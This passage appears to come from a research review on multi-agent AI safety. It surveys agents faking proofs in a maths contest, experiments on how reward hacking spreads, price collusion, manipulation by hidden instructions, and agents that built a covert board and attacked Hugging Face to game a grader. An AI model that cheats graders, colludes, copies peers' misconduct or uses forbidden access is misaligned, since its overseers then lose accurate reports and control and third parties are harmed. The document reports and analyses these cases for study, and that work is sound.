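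The complaints went to a feedback channel that the agents believed reached the organisers directly, but nobody read them until the run was over. The agents could not dispute an accepted proof, remove a file from the library or penalise a cheat. Paglieri and colleagues, quoted by tbreak, call the outcome "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity". They mean that many agents recognised the rule and argued for it, but could not enforce it.

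A person watching the channel might also have been too slow, since someone who checked it once an hour would quite possibly have missed the whole episode. An automatic rule could have acted sooner, for example by freezing the library once three agents had complained about the same file. The rule would need a penalty for false complaints, since losing agents would otherwise have a reason to freeze the contest.

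Paglieri and colleagues think that fixing the grader is not enough. They expect a long contest in which engineers patch flaws and agents find new ones, with the agents moving faster. Their alternative draws on Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities look after shared resources such as fisheries. They treat the library as a shared resource that false proofs polluted, and argue that its users need a say in the rules, penalties that start small and increase, and a way to settle disputes.

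That argument is weaker for this contest than for most work. A grader could have blocked the trick completely by comparing the statement Lean verified with the original, as some of the agents suggested. No comparable program can settle whether a business report is honest. Disputes and penalties would matter much more for work of that kind, which is most of what companies want agents to do.

### Experiments on which changes help

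A single run cannot show which feature of the contest caused the cheating. Vaid (2026) of Harvard Business School came closer in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* by changing one feature at a time. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round.

Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or tailoring code to them, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Honest agents could submit correct code that failed or report the fault, while those that cheated wrote code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

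Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' earlier submissions, labeled to show whether the system had accepted them. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

This supports prover-mu's account of its own change of mind, in which it took the grader's acceptance as permission. A sentence in the instructions had a similar effect on agents with no teammates to copy. When told that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty record, 4 of 68 agents in teams did. Discouragement also contributed, as 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none did with an empty record.

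But permission cannot be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied a cheat that the record marked as rejected. The record gave them both a working method and a reason to use it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated anyway. Detecting a cheat is not enough if others can still read the file. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting such files would help, which for the mathematics contest would have meant removing false proofs from the library.

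Several other remedies reduced cheating by very different amounts.

| Remedy | Agents that cheated without it | Agents that cheated with it |
|---|---|---|
| A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 96% | 68% |
| One honest agent's warning about a cheat with no label | 76% | 15% |
| Two such warnings | 76% | 3% |
| Warnings from honest agents in networks of 256 | 30% | 12% |

Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a direct comparison, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record showed the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. Vaid sees this as one reason the objectors in Google DeepMind's run failed, since the library held only accepted proofs. The practical advice is to accept work only after it has passed hidden tests and any warnings have reached the team.

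Agents in the two studies responded differently to a cheat that was accepted. In Google DeepMind's run, most of the agents that noticed the trick refused to use it, whereas almost all of Vaid's agents copied what they saw. The tasks may explain some of the difference, since Vaid's agents could not pass honestly, while Google DeepMind's had already proved 37 theorems.

The models also behaved differently. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This difference may not hold elsewhere. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

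Prover-theta had saved its trick for future runs, but it is unclear how long such a lesson lasts. Vaid gave agents a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of the others. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect had disappeared. A note that describes a working method in detail, as prover-theta's did, could have a longer-lasting effect.

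### The argument from shared environments

Both studies bear on a wider claim in Bariach and Law's essay about the hundred fishing boats, that safety depends on the environment agents share as well as on the agents themselves. Developers design agents one at a time and then release them into a place with no common norms, reputations or law. Bariach and Law compare this to the "state of nature" that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes described in 1651, in which people live in constant strife because no common power restrains them.

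They use the term "unruly swarms" for populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that nobody could predict by aligning each agent separately. They give two reasons to expect such swarms. First, agents that are each aligned may not be aligned as a group. Second, no real environment will contain only aligned agents, so the aligned ones will have to compete with others that ignore the rules.

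The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* puts the first of these points in engineering terms. Many safety properties of a system's parts do not carry over to the whole system. For instance, a group of agents may not accept correction from people even when each agent in it does.

The mathematics contest fits the essay closely. The lock rule put honest agents at a disadvantage, like the boats that turned back from the fishing grounds, and the agents that converted to cheating resemble the captains who kept going the next time. Vaid's results are stronger support because the shared record was changed deliberately, and the same model under the same rule then went from cheating rarely to cheating almost always.

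The evidence also limits the argument, because Claude Opus 5.5 faced the same record as the other models and never cheated. The choice of agent can therefore outweigh a bad environment, and Bariach and Law accept that training safe agents remains essential. The whistleblowers appealed to a shared rule, warned one another and organised a boycott within minutes, so they already had norms but lacked the power to enforce them. This is harder to reconcile with Bariach and Law's picture of agents without a social fabric.

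To escape the state of nature, Hobbes proposed a ruler whom everyone must obey, while Ostrom proposed that people govern a shared resource together. Google DeepMind was in effect the ruler of its contest, since it owned every agent and wrote every rule, but it was not monitoring the agents.

Clark finds this hopeful because the open board and library that spread the trick also let honest agents discover the fraud, and people could use such channels to watch for deception and step in. Agents without a shared channel sometimes improvise one, as several incidents in 2026 showed, which makes their activity harder for people to follow.

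One agent found the flaw in the first hour, and most of those that learned of it refused to use it. These figures do not support a claim as broad as Clark's less hopeful reading, that agents "really, really, really want to" cheat and to tell each other how. The Next Web also overstates the result when it says that the instruction not to cheat "failed entirely". Every agent received that instruction, so the run cannot show how many more would have cheated without it.

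### How far the result reaches

The same split between cheating and objecting appeared in other, independent runs, so it was not a fluke. The percentages are much less certain than the pattern because they come from a case study with one model, one flawed grader and one unusual rule about who gets credit. Changing any of these could change the percentages substantially.

The agents may also have treated the contest as a game. Prover-phi guessed that the organisers had planted the open problems "to test for exploitation and alignment". An agent that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might think a trick is harmless because nothing real is at stake. Either effect would make the figures a poor guide to how agents behave when they handle money or medical records.

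The run is still useful for studying two of the fund's questions, because it documents bad behaviour passing between agents and a failure being traced to its source. The tracing was possible because Google DeepMind had every agent's notes and messages. An overseer of a public market would have far less information.

The 100-agent run reveals less about how the number of agents and the links between them affect the result, since it cannot show what 1,000 agents would do. Vaid has some evidence that being in a large team did not by itself lead agents to cheat. With an empty record, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

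Links between agents mattered more. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Cheating reached 34% of agents when the links were random and 26% when neighbours were also linked to one another, but the experiment was too small to confirm the difference. When the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated.

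Neither study can answer the fund's central question, because in each study one party deployed all the agents. Suppose prover-theta had belonged to a company that earned money for each solved problem, and prover-beta to a university. The company might have been willing to let its agent cheat, and the university would have had to complain to whoever ran the library. That operator could have deleted the false proofs but not changed the company's agent. The company could also have returned the next day under a new name, which no agent in Google DeepMind's contest could do.

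## Experiments: agent teams and simulated markets

The mathematics contest did not include agents working alone for comparison, so nobody can tell whether the shared board and library helped the agents find honest proofs. Other experiments have compared groups of agents with single agents, or the outcomes of agent-run markets with the best outcomes possible in those markets.

### Forty-five agents searching for flaws

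Searching for security flaws in software suits a group of agents because one agent missing a flaw does not spoil the others' work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects. Each agent had the same instructions, its own virtual machine and access to a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic had agents work in parallel without contact, each searching an assigned part of the code.

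The table gives the results for the model Claude Mythos Preview. Tokens are the short pieces of text a model produces, and their number is a rough measure of cost.

| | Agents sharing a forum | Agents in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| The same, counting only core code | about 5 | 3.2 |

The group found three times as many flaws per token as the parallel agents. But the parallel agents had instructions to search only each project's core code, and about half of the group's flaws lay elsewhere. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on core code, and with only 21 flaws in the parallel run, chance could explain the remaining gap. Much of the group's advantage may therefore have come from its freedom to search anywhere, which a fairer test would have given the parallel agents too.

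Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The group missed nine that the parallel agents found, and the two searches together found 275. The agents in the group also built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, although they started with identical instructions. This specialisation gives some support to the theory of patchwork AGI, which depends on copies of the same model developing different skills.

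### When a team helps

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a broader comparison. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that are now old. A team had the same total budget as a single agent, an average of 4,800 tokens per task, so each member of a team of four had about 1,200.

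The researchers compared four team structures. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents debate with one another. A hybrid team combines an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents. The first three columns of figures show the percentage by which each team's score was above or below a single agent's.

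| Structure | Financial analysis | Planning in Minecraft | Repairing software | Share of all tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | +57% | −70% | −15% | 63% |
| Centralised | +81% | −50% | −3% | 54% |
| Decentralised | +75% | −42% | −5% | 52% |
| Hybrid | +73% | −39% | −2% | 55% |
| Single agent | – | – | – | 53% |

Financial analysis divides naturally into parts, so one agent can read company filings while another follows regulatory news. The best teams raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. Making an object in the video game Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the last. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, though every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up tokens they needed for the task.

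Across all the tasks and structures, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average. Teams mostly stopped helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. But decentralised teams still gained about 6% on office tasks where a single agent already succeeded 63% of the time. If the 45% threshold roughly holds, it supports the objection that patchwork AGI becomes less likely as single models improve.

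This conclusion may not apply to agents with larger token budgets. Anthropic's 45 agents used an average of 600,000 tokens each, 500 times as many as each member of a four-agent team had in the Google study. An agent with that many tokens can read its colleagues' messages and still have enough left for its own work.

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on records of what the agents did. They do not measure how many more tasks the teams failed. Independent teams failed 63% of the tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, and centralised teams failed about as often as a single agent. An orchestrator that checks the work therefore seems to prevent most of the harm, but on average it did not make the team better than one agent.

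The best team size was small. Teams in the Google study had up to nine members, and those built on Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents developing applications used the fewest tokens per agent in groups of about eight.

### When agents depend on one another

Agents have to coordinate when they build one product together, which they mostly don't need to do when they search for flaws. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to make an online fantasy game in 12 hours. Agents had to propose merging any new code into the shared version. Larger groups merged a smaller share of these proposals, and the drop was steep for the two oldest models. Groups of 80 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 made 980 proposals and left most of them unresolved.

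Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their proposals, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Claude Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of the work. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Agents running on the same model also tended to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their copy of the code the same name. This tendency did more damage when agents shared a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. The result resembled the congestion trap that Franklin and colleagues described, but nobody had caused it deliberately.

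Discussion can also make a group less accurate than one well-informed agent. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, and together these pointed to the better one. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so 17–36% of the time, less often than if they had guessed. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. More communication may not solve this. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment with seven agents in which more connections led to faster agreement but also a higher risk of confident mistakes.

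One experiment resembled the situation the fund is concerned with, in which agents serve different principals. Anthropic gave three agents the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another out of accounts and wrote scripts to shut down one another's work, although each was only following its instructions.

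How the conflict ended depended on the model. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs, whereas most runs with the two oldest models ended by force or not at all. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave way. This was a sensible way to stop fighting, but it meant that two of the three agents abandoned their instructions, which their owners might have objected to if each agent had belonged to a different company.

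### A simulated market for meals and repairs

Unlike the members of a team, the members of a market do not need a common goal. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market built mainly by researchers at Microsoft. In the larger version, 100 customer agents bought from 300 business agents, which represented invented restaurants or building contractors. A customer agent might look for a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating. It could search, ask questions, receive offers and pay.

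The researchers scored each purchase by the customer's utility:

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*

*V* is the value of having the request met, set at twice the average price of the items. *F* is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 otherwise, and *P* is the price. If a dish costs $10 on average, buying it for $9 at a suitable restaurant scores 20 − 9 = 11. Buying it for $7 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating the customer asked for scores 0 − 7 = −7. An agent that looks only at prices can therefore leave its customer worse off than if it had bought nothing.

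When the researchers gave customer agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They did worse with an ordinary search, though the stronger models still beat a simple rule of buying the right dish at the lowest price without checking anything else.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total utility fell by 4% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was on its lowest reasoning setting, which may have lowered its score. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. The extra options did not help because the agents did not compare them properly.

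The agents also favoured the first business to make an offer, accepting the first of three offers 60–100% of the time and rarely the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10- to 30-fold, though it was only 4.5-fold when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. In such a market, a restaurant might earn more by replying a second faster than by improving its food.

Some businesses tried to manipulate customers with false awards, invented reviews, warnings about competitors or hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts, but GPT-4o and two small open models did not. Hidden instructions often led those three models to send all their payments to the dishonest business.

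Developers have since replaced the models in this study, so its scores are mostly of historical interest. But the simulation is free to use, and a team could run the same tests on current models. The study's main limits are that its customers and businesses were invented and that no agent could learn from earlier purchases, so cheating a customer could not hurt a restaurant's reputation.

### Markets in 2026

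Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real customers instead of invented ones. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained in ordinary language without consulting anyone. They agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods, including a snowboard identical to one its buyer already owned.

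The company also ran three copies of the market without real exchanges. In two of the four markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent. The median price was $12. People did not notice the difference. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant the deal was fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06.

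The agents acted for 69 people with different interests, which makes this experiment more realistic than the restaurant market. But Anthropic deployed every agent and could have stopped them all. The participants were also colleagues who had volunteered, so they had little reason to cheat one another, whereas a public market would include strangers, companies and criminals.

Later models did not make markets reliably competitive. In Anthropic's August 2026 study, three to eight agents sold the same product, each instructed to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched prices to the penny by reading one another's public listings, so banning private messages would not have been enough to protect buyers.

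Market rules that work for people may also work less well for agents. In a double auction, buyers announce what they will pay and sellers what they will accept, and human traders usually settle near the price at which supply equals demand. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic double-auction experiments with agents. The agents' markets approached that price more slowly than human markets or never reached it, so the goods went less often to the buyers who valued them most.

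*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) examined markets where sellers, like car mechanics, know better than customers what the customers need. Compared with people in an earlier experiment, agents gave much more of their business to a single seller and usually paid less. Human sellers cheated to varying degrees, whereas agent sellers tended to cheat almost always or almost never. Letting customers verify what they had received consistently made human markets more efficient, but not agent markets.

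Small choices in the software around the agents can change such results. *When Guardrails Look Effective* (2026) describes a simulated market in which a safeguard seemed to work well, but most of the effect depended on that software. Stronger incentives did not steadily change the sellers' profits, so it is doubtful that the agents were behaving like sellers. Researchers who test a market rule on agents should repeat the test with different software and confirm that the agents respond to money.

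### From hundreds of agents to millions

None of these groups comes near the millions of agents that the fund has in mind.

| Experiment | Agents | Possible pairs | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's team tasks | up to 9 | 36 | One short task |
| Flaw search | 45 | 990 | 27 million tokens |
| Office market | 69 | 2,346 | Up to a week |
| Game building | up to 80 | 3,160 | 12 hours |
| Simulated restaurants | 400 | 79,800 | One round of shopping |
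| A population of the size the fund describes | 1,000,000 | about 500 billion | Indefinite |

Extending a trend from small teams to millions of agents can give absurd results. Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns a team took rose with the number of agents *n* roughly as 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724. For ten agents this gives about 157 turns. For a million it gives about 60 billion, or 60,000 for each agent. The formula describes small teams working on one task, and a million agents would not organise themselves that way.

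The choice a group settles on can also depend on its size. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied a game in which two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if they match. After many rounds, nearly every population settles on one word. For one pair of words, agents built on a Llama model preferred the first word individually, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the second, so a test with five agents would have wrongly predicted what larger groups choose.

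In small groups, luck in the early rounds often decides which word wins. In large groups, these chance effects cancel out, and the way agents respond to their memories pushes the group towards the same word every time. In one series with a GPT model, the favoured word won 63% of the time in the smallest population, then 72%, 98% and 100% as the population grew. Large populations can therefore be easier to predict than small ones. But the size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, and nobody could have worked it out from a test of 24 agents.

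In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) show what a developer would have to measure to make such predictions. They simulated 1,000 agents that decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of their contacts had shared it. They first estimated *f*(*m*, *k*), the chance that an agent shares the post when *m* of its *k* contacts have done so, by questioning the model on its own 200 times for each combination of *m* and *k*.

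The proportion *m*/*k* was not enough to predict whether an agent would share a post. An agent almost never shared a post when two of its ten contacts had, but when 20 of its 100 contacts had, the chance was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions based on the proportion alone were often badly wrong about how far a post would spread. Predictions that used both *m* and *k* closely matched the full simulation, including the points at which a few more initial sharers made a post spread much further. In one sparse network, a post that 1.6% of agents shared at the start went on to reach 73%.

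This is encouraging for the fund's hope of predicting a group's behavior from its members, as long as researchers test each member under the conditions it will face in the group. The agents here had no memory, so the only information they had was two numbers and the post, and they could answer only yes or no. A shopping agent with a browser, a budget and months of past purchases could face far more situations than anyone could test.

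### Cheaper stand-ins

Most simulations of language-model agents stop at a few hundred or a thousand agents, according to *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026). Simulations with millions of agents usually save money by not running the full model for every decision. Flint and colleagues recorded a model's choice probabilities for every possible memory, then drew agents' choices from that record. This works well in a game with two words, where an agent that remembers its last five encounters, each with four possible outcomes, has only 1,024 possible full memories. Agents that hold conversations have too many possible memories to record this way.

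Zheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *APS*, used a method that can handle more varied agents. They simulated the opinions of up to ten million people over eight rounds of news about an imaginary chemical attack. Their program groups similar agents, runs the full model for a few in each group, and gives the others a blend of those answers. It runs the model separately for agents with unusual profiles. It also checks a sample of the blended answers and uses the errors to correct the totals.

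They then ran the full simulation to see how much accuracy the shortcut had lost. The third column shows the difference between the two sets of totals.

| Agents | Share of model calls made | Difference in totals | Agents with the same final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 26% | 0.014 | 66% |
| 100,000 | 22% | 0.021 | 64% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.062 | 52% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.3% | 0.094 | 54% |

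At ten million agents, the method cut the number of calls by a factor of 381 and the time from nearly ten days to 27 hours. The totals became less accurate, but how much of this was due to size is unclear from the table, because the larger runs also made a smaller share of the calls and used a different model. A rival method that trained a small model on a constant 10% of the calls also became less accurate, with its error rising from 0.166 at 10,000 agents to 0.264 at ten million.

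A stand-in can be right about most individual agents and still be wrong about the group. If 5% of agents would change their minds after reading a message, a stand-in that predicts no change is right about 95% of them but misses the message's effect entirely. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports a milder version of this problem among five small models considered for imitating a large one. They were almost equally accurate on single decisions but differed much more in how often their agents changed their minds.

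*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports more encouraging findings. The researchers reproduced the overall results of eight published simulations for a few dollars. The paper argues that what each agent can perceive determines whether a cheap stand-in will work and how its error changes with population size. Two of the researchers' advance predictions failed, but they traced both failures to curvature in the agents' responses.

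Preserving the overall results may be the wrong goal for safety research. In the mathematics contest, the cheating began with a single agent, prover-theta. A simulation that gave prover-theta the typical answer of similar agents would have shown no cheating. Using the full model for agents with unusual profiles might not have helped, because nothing distinguished prover-theta in advance.

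## Observation: public agent networks and the incidents of 2026

Simulating a million agents requires simplifications because every agent costs money to run. On a public network, owners pay for their own agents, and anyone can read what the agents write. But researchers can't replay events with one rule changed, and they often can't tell whether an agent or a person wrote a message.

### Moltbook's millions

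Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote there much as people do on Reddit, and the site invites people only to watch. More than 150,000 agents registered in the first three days, according to Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). They appeared to found a religion about crustaceans, declare humanity obsolete and invent a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

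Moltbook is a public site for AI agents, with over two million registered according to *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026). The paper describes it as the largest public society made up only of agents, with no human users taking part. However, the security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that people could post while posing as agents, and that the site had no way to check that an "agent" was an AI. Wiz also found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 owners, or 88 agents for each person, and anyone could register more agents with a simple program.

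*OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reproduces Moltbook's homepage, which showed 2.8 million registered agents but only 1.5 million posts, so at least 46% of the agents had never written a post. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from the site's first five months and counted the agents that wrote them.

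| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Registered agents, according to the homepage | over 2.8 million |
| Registered agents, when Wiz saw the database | 1.5 million |
| Owners of those 1.5 million agents | about 17,000 |
| Agents that wrote at least once in Lai and colleagues' collection | 181,585 |
| Agents in the collection that wrote regularly and at least ten times | 30,076 |

### Agents or their owners

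*When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners shape their agents by writing files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting habits. Some owners dictate almost everything, while others leave the agent a good deal of freedom. An agent that praises a cryptocurrency all day may just be following its owner's instructions.

Li looked for more direct influence, in which a person tells an agent to post now. OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents, wakes each one on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured evenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give a coefficient of 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give 1.3.

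Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by people. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in a two-week period, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

Li used a Moltbook outage to check the method. The platform went offline for about 44 hours after the security breach, and owners then had to reconnect their agents by hand. Agents with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, far more than their usual share, as expected if their owners were paying close attention.

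Timing is an imperfect clue. If an agent posted every four hours for a week, except for two days when its owner's computer was off, its coefficient would be 1.4, in the human range, even though nobody told it what to write. A person could also schedule an advertisement every four hours and appear autonomous. Li found no link between an agent's timing and how promotional its posts were, so the percentages are rough.

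Li traced six viral themes, including the religion and the hostility to humanity, and found that none clearly began with an autonomous agent. Four showed signs of human involvement, the site's design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the sixth was mixed. Four accounts that posted within a second of one another had written 32% of all comments. After the site intervened, their share of activity fell to 0.5%.

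### Few conversations and narrow subjects

Agents on Moltbook interacted little with one another. Li found that 93.8% of comments responded directly to a post instead of continuing a conversation. Autonomous agents returned one another's comments 23 times less often than people do on human networks. An earlier study that Li cites found that about a third of all messages were copies of viral templates.

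In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, Garcia and colleagues (2026) counted 19 million comments among about 185,000 active agents. These agents form about 17 billion possible pairs. Each comment replies to at most one other agent, so the comments can have linked only about 0.1% of the pairs.

Garcia and colleagues also found patterns common on human forums, such as a few posts getting most of the attention and interest fading over time. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received about 97% of all upvotes. These patterns are weak evidence that the agents formed a society, since any site that shows popular posts first will tend to produce them, whether the voters are people or agents.

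Lai and colleagues measured how varied the agents' writing was. They used a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers and calculated the distance between texts. Identical texts have a distance of 0, and unrelated posts by two Reddit users have a distance of about 0.89.

| Average distance | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Between one author's texts in the same week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
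| Between a text and the most similar ones by other authors | 0.32 | 0.50 |

The agents repeated themselves and one another far more than people did. They also became more repetitive with age, as the distance between an agent's own texts fell by 0.013 a week over its first four weeks, while Reddit users showed no decline. The total drop was only about 0.04 or 0.05 in a month, compared with an initial gap of roughly 0.3. Most of the sameness was present from the start, so interaction on the site cannot have caused it. The evidence that agents grew more like one another is weaker. The effect was small, and when the researchers compared older and newer agents in the same week, the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

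People also influenced how varied the posts were. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners of agents whose posts stood out from those of other agents. Among owners whose agents also wrote on a wide range of topics, 69% said they judged their agent by its originality, compared with 39% of the other owners. One owner noticed an agent "always responding to the same stuff" and broadened its subject from affordable food to finance. Another did not much care what the agent wrote as long as it earned points. The survey was small and cannot prove that the owners' attitudes caused the difference, but it is another reason not to attribute the posts to the agents alone.

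### The nearest thing to the fund's population

Moltbook is still the closest match to what the fund wants to study. Its agents belong to thousands of people, share one environment and have kept interacting for months, and no one controls them all. None of the market experiments represented more than 69 people.

Behaviour on public agent networks is weak evidence of emergence because observers cannot tell what comes from the agents and what comes from their owners. To call a pattern emergent, a researcher must show that it was not already present in the individual agents or their instructions. A religion that an owner asked for does not qualify, nor does a phrase that thousands of agents copied from a template.

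The agents also had little at stake. A post threatening humanity is only text, whereas a shopping agent that bids up a price costs somebody money. Calm on Moltbook would not mean that a market would also be calm, because agents on Moltbook rarely answer one another, so a cascade has few chances to spread.

Moltbook is more informative about exposure to attacks. Li cites an analysis that found malicious instructions in 2.6% of the site's content. If these were spread evenly, an agent that read 100 items would have a 93% chance of seeing at least one. *When Agents Talk* describes people getting around the site's verification to post spam and hidden instructions in bulk. A count of posts doesn't show how often agents obeyed such instructions.

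### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Will Anderson's August review for the Cooperative AI Foundation treats the attack as a leading example of a multi-agent safety failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. The three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, which both study AI risks, spent six days at OpenAI examining records.

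To measure how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible, perhaps 30–40% according to the test's designers. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to fool the automatic grader. Some noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages, and on 8 July one of them left a request for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages.

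About 1,200 agents eventually used this improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Of the messages that the investigators could classify, more than half shared information or ideas, and most of the others were questions and requests. The agents also shared tools and login details that people had left exposed online.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents agreed on words for reserving a shared resource or vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically. A few risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. But the system often broke down. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none and went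 ahead.

The attack grew out of the effort to fool the grader. About 700 agents took part, looking for data held by Hugging Face that might reveal how the grader worked. They had found a way to produce passing answers within hours of starting the message board, but they attacked Hugging Face because they expected a second check to disqualify them. OpenAI had not included that check.

### "Peers doing it"

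Some agents cited what others were doing as a reason to take part. Anderson quotes one that justified continuing with "peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but were inclined to help their peers and thought the results would be useful to everyone. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Participation was about 20% until one agent confirmed that a way in worked, and then it climbed quickly.

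That is a much higher rate than in Google DeepMind's mathematics contest, where most agents that noticed the cheating refused to join. Anderson knew of no agent that had tried to report or stop the attack. At least one declined to take part after concluding that the others' actions were malicious, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, the version of the investigation posted on the forum LessWrong.

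The 90% figure exaggerates how easily agents lead one another to misbehave. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the lowest number that fits "tens of thousands", the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them.

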